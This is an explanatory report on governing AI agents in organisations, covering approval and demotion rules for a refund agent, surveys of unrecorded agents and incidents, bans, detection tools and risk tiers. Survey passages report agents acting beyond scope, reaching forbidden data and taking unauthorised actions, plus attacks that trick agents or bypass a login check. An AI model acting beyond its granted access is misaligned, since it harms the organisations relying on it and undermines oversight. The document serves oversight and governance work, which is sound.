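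Most of these schemes make promotion slow and demotion fast. Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise every promotion but make demotion automatic. *HAIF* lets any team member demote an agent without formal approval. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, demotes an agent automatically if, for example, a new model worsens one of its quality measures. The imbalance makes sense when mistakes cost more than reviews. Keeping an unnecessary approval gate wastes $1 of a clerk's time on each refund, but removing a necessary one can lose the shop $100.

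### Rules for small refunds

The shop could adopt the following rules, which assume that clerks catch 60% of bad refunds and that the shop tolerates a 1% failure rate.

| What happens | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Clerks find nothing wrong with a batch of 500 proposed refunds, and every test attack fails | The head of customer service may let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 alone |
| An audit of 50 finds one bad refund | Staff review another 250 |
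| An audit of 50 finds two or more bad refunds, or a real attack succeeds | Every refund needs a clerk's approval again from that day |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Clerks approve every refund until the agent has passed the old complaints and a new batch |
| The agent has lost its autonomy | Staff fix the cause and then start a new batch of 500 |

The audit rule has to balance the risk of demoting an acceptable agent against the risk of missing a bad one. If the shop demoted the agent after a single bad refund, an agent with a tolerable failure rate of 1% would lose its autonomy in 39% of audits. Waiting for two bad refunds reduces that to 9%, but an agent that fails 5% of the time then has a 28% chance of keeping its autonomy after an audit, compared with 8% under the stricter rule. The extra review of 250 refunds makes it less likely that such an agent will go unnoticed.

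If clerks correct an agent fairly often, it has almost no chance of passing the 500-refund test, but it may still qualify for smaller amounts. Suppose clerks reject 20 of 1,000 proposals. The true rejection rate could plausibly be as high as 2.9%, and clerks catch only 60% of bad proposals, so up to about 4.8% of proposals may be bad. Bad refunds of $100 each could then cost the shop $4.80 per proposal, far more than the $1 it spends on a review, while bad refunds of $20 each would cost at most 96 cents per proposal. If small refunds go wrong no more often than large ones, the shop could let the agent pay refunds of up to $20 without review and leave the rest to the clerks.

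## What happens when agents run without governance

The shop can consider a $20 limit because it has a log of 1,000 proposed refunds with a clerk's decision on each. Many organisations have no comparable log for their agents. An ungoverned agent runs without an approved owner, defined permissions or a reviewed log, so nobody can work out how often it fails.

Suppose Lena, who buys the shop's stock, sets up an assistant agent to chase late deliveries. She connects it to her work email and her login for a supplier's ordering site without telling anyone. Her manager finds out three months later. The shop has no list of the emails the agent sent or the orders it changed, so the manager can't tell whether one change in 1,000 was bad or one in ten. Banning the agent may be over-restriction, meaning the shop loses useful work whose risk was acceptable. Letting it continue leaves the shop with unmeasured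 exposure, which is possible harm it can't estimate without records.

A ban could also make the next decision harder, because if Lena moves the agent to her own laptop, the shop will have even less information about it. Plenty of survey evidence shows that organisations lack records of their agents, but there is much less evidence that missing records lead them to forbid safe work, or that bans hide agents instead of stopping them.

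### How many organisations lack records

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In the survey, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. 70% let AI make decisions or take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. At least 21% of organisations (70% minus 49%) have therefore given AI more authority without being able to see and audit everything it does.

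Only a quarter of respondents chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, the security company that published the survey, says this is because permissions are hard to define for a new agent and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. He says organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

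The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82% of them had discovered an agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so several times. The title overstates the finding, because the respondents already knew about these agents by the time of the survey.

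The Alliance argues that this finding contradicts the 68% of respondents who were highly confident of their visibility. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, but the two can be consistent. A company may be confident because it searched for agents it hadn't known about and found them. Companies that found none may not have searched.

SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) reports on research by ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, in which 74% of organisations had more AI tools than they expected. They had estimated that about a third of employees used AI day to day, but the actual median was 58%. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, so they don't show how many agents the organisations had missed.

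A Palo Alto Networks report found that 40% of organisations struggle to retrace their agents' actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*). Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, and only 21% said they had mature governance for agents. Deloitte describes such governance as including audit trails, monitoring and clear limits on what agents may decide.

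### What counts as an incident

In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 65% of respondents reported at least one incident involving an agent in the past year. The figure was 47% in *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey the Alliance had published six days earlier. Other surveys vary even more. The figure is 58% in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 65% in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026), and 76% in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026), which covers the survey that Zorz describes. It rises to 95% in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) and 98% in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026).

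Much of the variation probably comes from what each survey counted:

| Source and company behind the survey | Respondents and date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | Published April 2026 | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
| Okta | 292 executives, March 2026 | An AI-related security issue or a close call | 58% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 professionals, January 2026 | An incident related to an agent | 65% |
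| Mascellino, on a survey by the research firm EMA | Published September 2026 | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Lagonsin, on Illumio's survey | 1,100 decision-makers, October 2026 | An AI-related security issue or warning sign | 76% |
| Pogorelec, on Trellix's survey | 600 heads of security, October 2026 | "Insider risk" from agents | 95% |
| Economist Enterprise, supported by Rubrik | 804 executives, December 2025 to January 2026 | A "disruptive" incident related to an agent | 98% |

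Illumio's 76% is partly the result of a loose definition. It includes the 35% of respondents who said AI had recommended something that would have created a security risk if followed, even though a person who rejects such a recommendation prevents an incident. Smaller shares reported things AI had actually done: 26% said an agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval, 24% that AI had reached data it shouldn't have, and 24% that it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

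Most of the companies behind these surveys sell products meant to fix the problems the surveys describe. Token Security, for instance, sells software that finds agents and controls their access. It paid for the January survey and helped write the questions, although the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. A sponsor can get an alarming result without falsifying anything, by choosing which questions to ask and how broadly to word them.

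Self-reporting can also make the figures too low, because respondents can report only the incidents they noticed. A company with no logs might report none while a company with excellent logs reports five, so ranking the two by reported incidents would wrongly make the first look safer.

None of these percentages is a failure rate, because the surveys don't count how many actions the agents took. A company with one incident in a million actions and a company with one in 50 would both answer "yes".

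The gap between 84% and 49% in Illumio's survey is better evidence, because the same people answered both questions and so Illumio's choice of respondents can't explain the difference. A company that logged 99% of its agents' actions would fail the "every action" standard. But an agent's owner needs a nearly complete record to calculate a failure rate, so that standard is the right one for deciding how much autonomy to grant.

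### Evidence of over-restriction

There is far less evidence that organisations forbid too much. In December 2025, a research firm surveyed 250 senior security professionals for Apono, which sells access controls for people and agents. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 98% said security and data concerns had affected their agent projects. For 77% this meant moderate slowdowns or extra scrutiny, and for 21% significant delays or a reduced scope.

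The survey can't show whether the delayed projects would have been acceptably safe without the extra scrutiny, so some of the delays may not have been over-restriction. An organisation that cancels a project never finds out how the agent would have performed, so over-restriction leaves less evidence than a failure such as a deleted database.

Cisco's *Agentic AI Infographic* (2026) comes closest to linking missing records with limits on agents' use. It reports that only 5% of organisations were deploying agents in production, and attributes this to security concerns including poor visibility and auditability of agents' actions, regulatory violations, and attackers tricking agents. Given the other concerns, better logs might not have changed many decisions. The 5% is also hard to reconcile with Rubrik's *Guide to AI Agent Security*, in which 57% of enterprises had at least ten agents in production.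 In that survey of 200 executives, 43% named security and governance as the main barrier to using more.

None of these surveys compares organisations that have good logs with similar ones that don't. Microsoft (2026) argues that organisations that build in controls from the start will be able to move faster. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such controls, and a company that already manages its software well might find both the controls and the agents easier to introduce. A large employer could test the idea by switching on full logging in half its departments and comparing how much agent work each half approved a year later.

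Illumio's survey suggests that organisations without records more often give AI too much authority than too little. Of the respondents, 70% had let AI make decisions that people used to approve, and 56% were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Missing records may still make some managers cautious.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands and use its owner's accounts. South Korean companies including Naver, Kakao and Danggeun have banned it, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned employees not to install it on office devices.

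OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) also names Meta. The Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* is narrower, describing a Meta executive who told his own team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. In the same report, Jason Grad, who runs a 20-person startup, told staff to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts.

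These bans may have been justified. OpenClaw had flaws that let attackers bypass its login check and plant text in its logs, and companies such as Nvidia were soon working on safer versions. A company could reasonably ban the original and approve a safer version later. Keeping the ban without ever testing a safer version would be over-restriction.

### Do bans reduce use or hide it?

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Australian researchers interviewed leaders at 27 communications, energy and water companies for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). Leaders at 26 of the companies reported that staff used AI without approval. The other company had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular.

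That exception could mean that early blocking works, or equally that staff use AI on their phones, where the company can't detect it. Several leaders at other companies expected a ban to lead to this kind of hidden use, and one said that on personal devices "we can't see it at all". These are managers' opinions, though, since the researchers didn't interview the staff themselves.

The interviews were also almost entirely about chatbots. No leader knew of an unapproved agent, compared with 82% in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey. Infrastructure companies may be more cautious than most, and the Alliance counted automated workflows as well as agents. Some of the leaders may also have had agents they didn't know about.

 

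Some staff evade bans on AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that prohibited generative AI. Some admitted to using it secretly, and three participants used it on their personal laptops. The sample is tiny, and these workers had an unusually strong reason to break the rule, because without AI they expected to be slower than their colleagues.

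*Beyond Code* (2025) reports similar evidence from a national ban. When Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, searches for "VPN", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose and returned to normal afterwards. The searches show that people were looking for a way around the ban, but not how many found one or how many stopped using ChatGPT.

Surveys of workers are a poor way to fill that gap. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites research in which people reported rates of generative AI use up to 40% lower for themselves than for others. In Okta's survey, 52% of 492 office workers admitted using AI tools without approval, and the true share may be higher because of such underreporting. But everyone in that sample had worked with AI in the previous three months, which would make the share too high for workers in general.

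A ban can reduce use and hide it at the same time. Suppose 60 employees at a company use an assistant agent, and after a ban 40 stop while 20 continue at home. Use has fallen by two-thirds, but the company now has no record of the rest. Whether the company is safer depends on what those 20 agents can reach. An agent on Lena's own laptop can still change the shop's orders if she gives it her work login, which is why Grad's ban covered accounts as well as hardware.

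Prohibition may also discourage people from disclosing that they use AI. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that freelancers were more willing to volunteer that they had used AI when policies encouraged its use, while clients more often demanded disclosure when policies discouraged or prohibited it. Employees may behave differently from freelancers, but an employer that bans agents should expect few people to admit using them.

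### Finding the agents

An organisation has to discover its agents first, because it can't assign an owner or permissions to an agent it doesn't know about. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that many organisations let agents work within limits and step in only when something unusual happens. That arrangement doesn't cover agents that nobody has set limits for.

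Discovery may become more urgent if agents create other agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, model the number of unapproved scripts, automations and agents in an organisation as

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

where Xₜ is the number in month t and δ is the share that the organisation retires each month. Aₜ is the number of employees using unapproved agents, each of whom creates ρ new items a month. A fraction φ of the existing items can act as agents, and each of those creates σ more. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially.

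In one example, σφ is 0.10 and the organisation retires 5% of its items a month, so the total grows by at least 5% a month. If better discovery lets it retire 15%, and each employee creates one item every two months, the total levels off at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these numbers to show how the model behaves. They know of no measurement of σ, so nobody can say whether any real organisation is near the threshold.

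Agent Detector is a program that scans Windows computers every hour for AI agents. It checks whether software that runs commands is also connected to a known AI service, because ordinary programming tools also run commands and connect to the internet. It combines this with evidence such as installed programs and settings files, but doesn't read prompts or documents.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, repeating the test five times. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agents, identical except that the copies connected to an ordinary service instead of an AI model. Two simpler detectors that relied only on behaviour flagged all three copies. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found all 12 agents in most runs.

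The result is encouraging but provides little evidence of how Agent Detector would perform on a real company's computers. The researchers had corrected two rules after earlier versions failed the same test. Agent Detector also misses agents that run for only a few seconds, and single scans detected an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. If such an agent stayed intermittently active all day and each scan were independent, eight hourly scans would have a 96% chance of finding it.

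A laptop scan also can't find agents that run entirely on another company's servers. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 40% of respondents had found unknown agents in online software with built-in automation. The shop can look for such agents by asking its payment provider and email service which keys and connected apps are active. Any that don't match a known program need an explanation. That check would miss Lena's agent, which uses her own login, but a scan of her work laptop might find it.

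When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents before an organisation knows which ones it has only pushes them into less visible places.

### From registration to risk tiers

Once the shop has found Lena's agent, it can register the agent with Lena as its owner and record its purpose and the systems it uses. Agents often lack a defined owner. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had one.

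Registration has to be quick, or people will avoid it. Of the workers in Okta's survey who had used unapproved tools, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult, while only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval. More training on the rules would therefore do little for most of them. The shop could promise an answer within a day and let staff register existing agents without punishment.

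Next, the shop gives the agent a default scope, a small set of permissions that every new agent gets until someone assesses it. Lena's agent might read delivery dates and draft emails for her to send, but not change orders. It gets its own credential, which expires after 30 days unless she renews it, and Lena changes the password it had been using. Expiry also cuts off access for agents that people abandon, which matters because only 21% of respondents in the January survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

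An organisation with no records of an agent's work and no way to limit what it can do has to choose between two mistakes, banning the agent or accepting a risk nobody has measured. A default scope gives Lena's manager another option. If Lena reads each email before sending it, the shop doesn't need to know how often the agent writes a bad one.

The shop can then start a useful log, because the agent no longer shares Lena's login. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' actions from people's. The shop should still keep any older records, since they may be the only evidence of what the agent did in its first three months.

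Logging can cause some over-restriction. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on an AI system's recommendations 14% less when a human resources specialist could see that they were relying on them, and their answers became less accurate. The shop can reduce this effect by keeping the agent's log away from anyone who assesses Lena's performance.

Tiering comes last because it draws on the log. After a few weeks, the shop can count how often Lena corrects the agent's drafts. It might then let the agent send routine delivery reminders alone, but require her approval for anything that changes an order. In the January survey, 53% of organisations already let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. But when an agent exceeded its scope, only 11% blocked the action automatically.

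Only discovery has a measured result so far. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends similar steps but doesn't report whether organisations that took them had fewer incidents or approved more work. The shop can collect that evidence itself if, from the day it opens its register, it records how many agents staff report, how many requests it refuses and how many incidents it finds.
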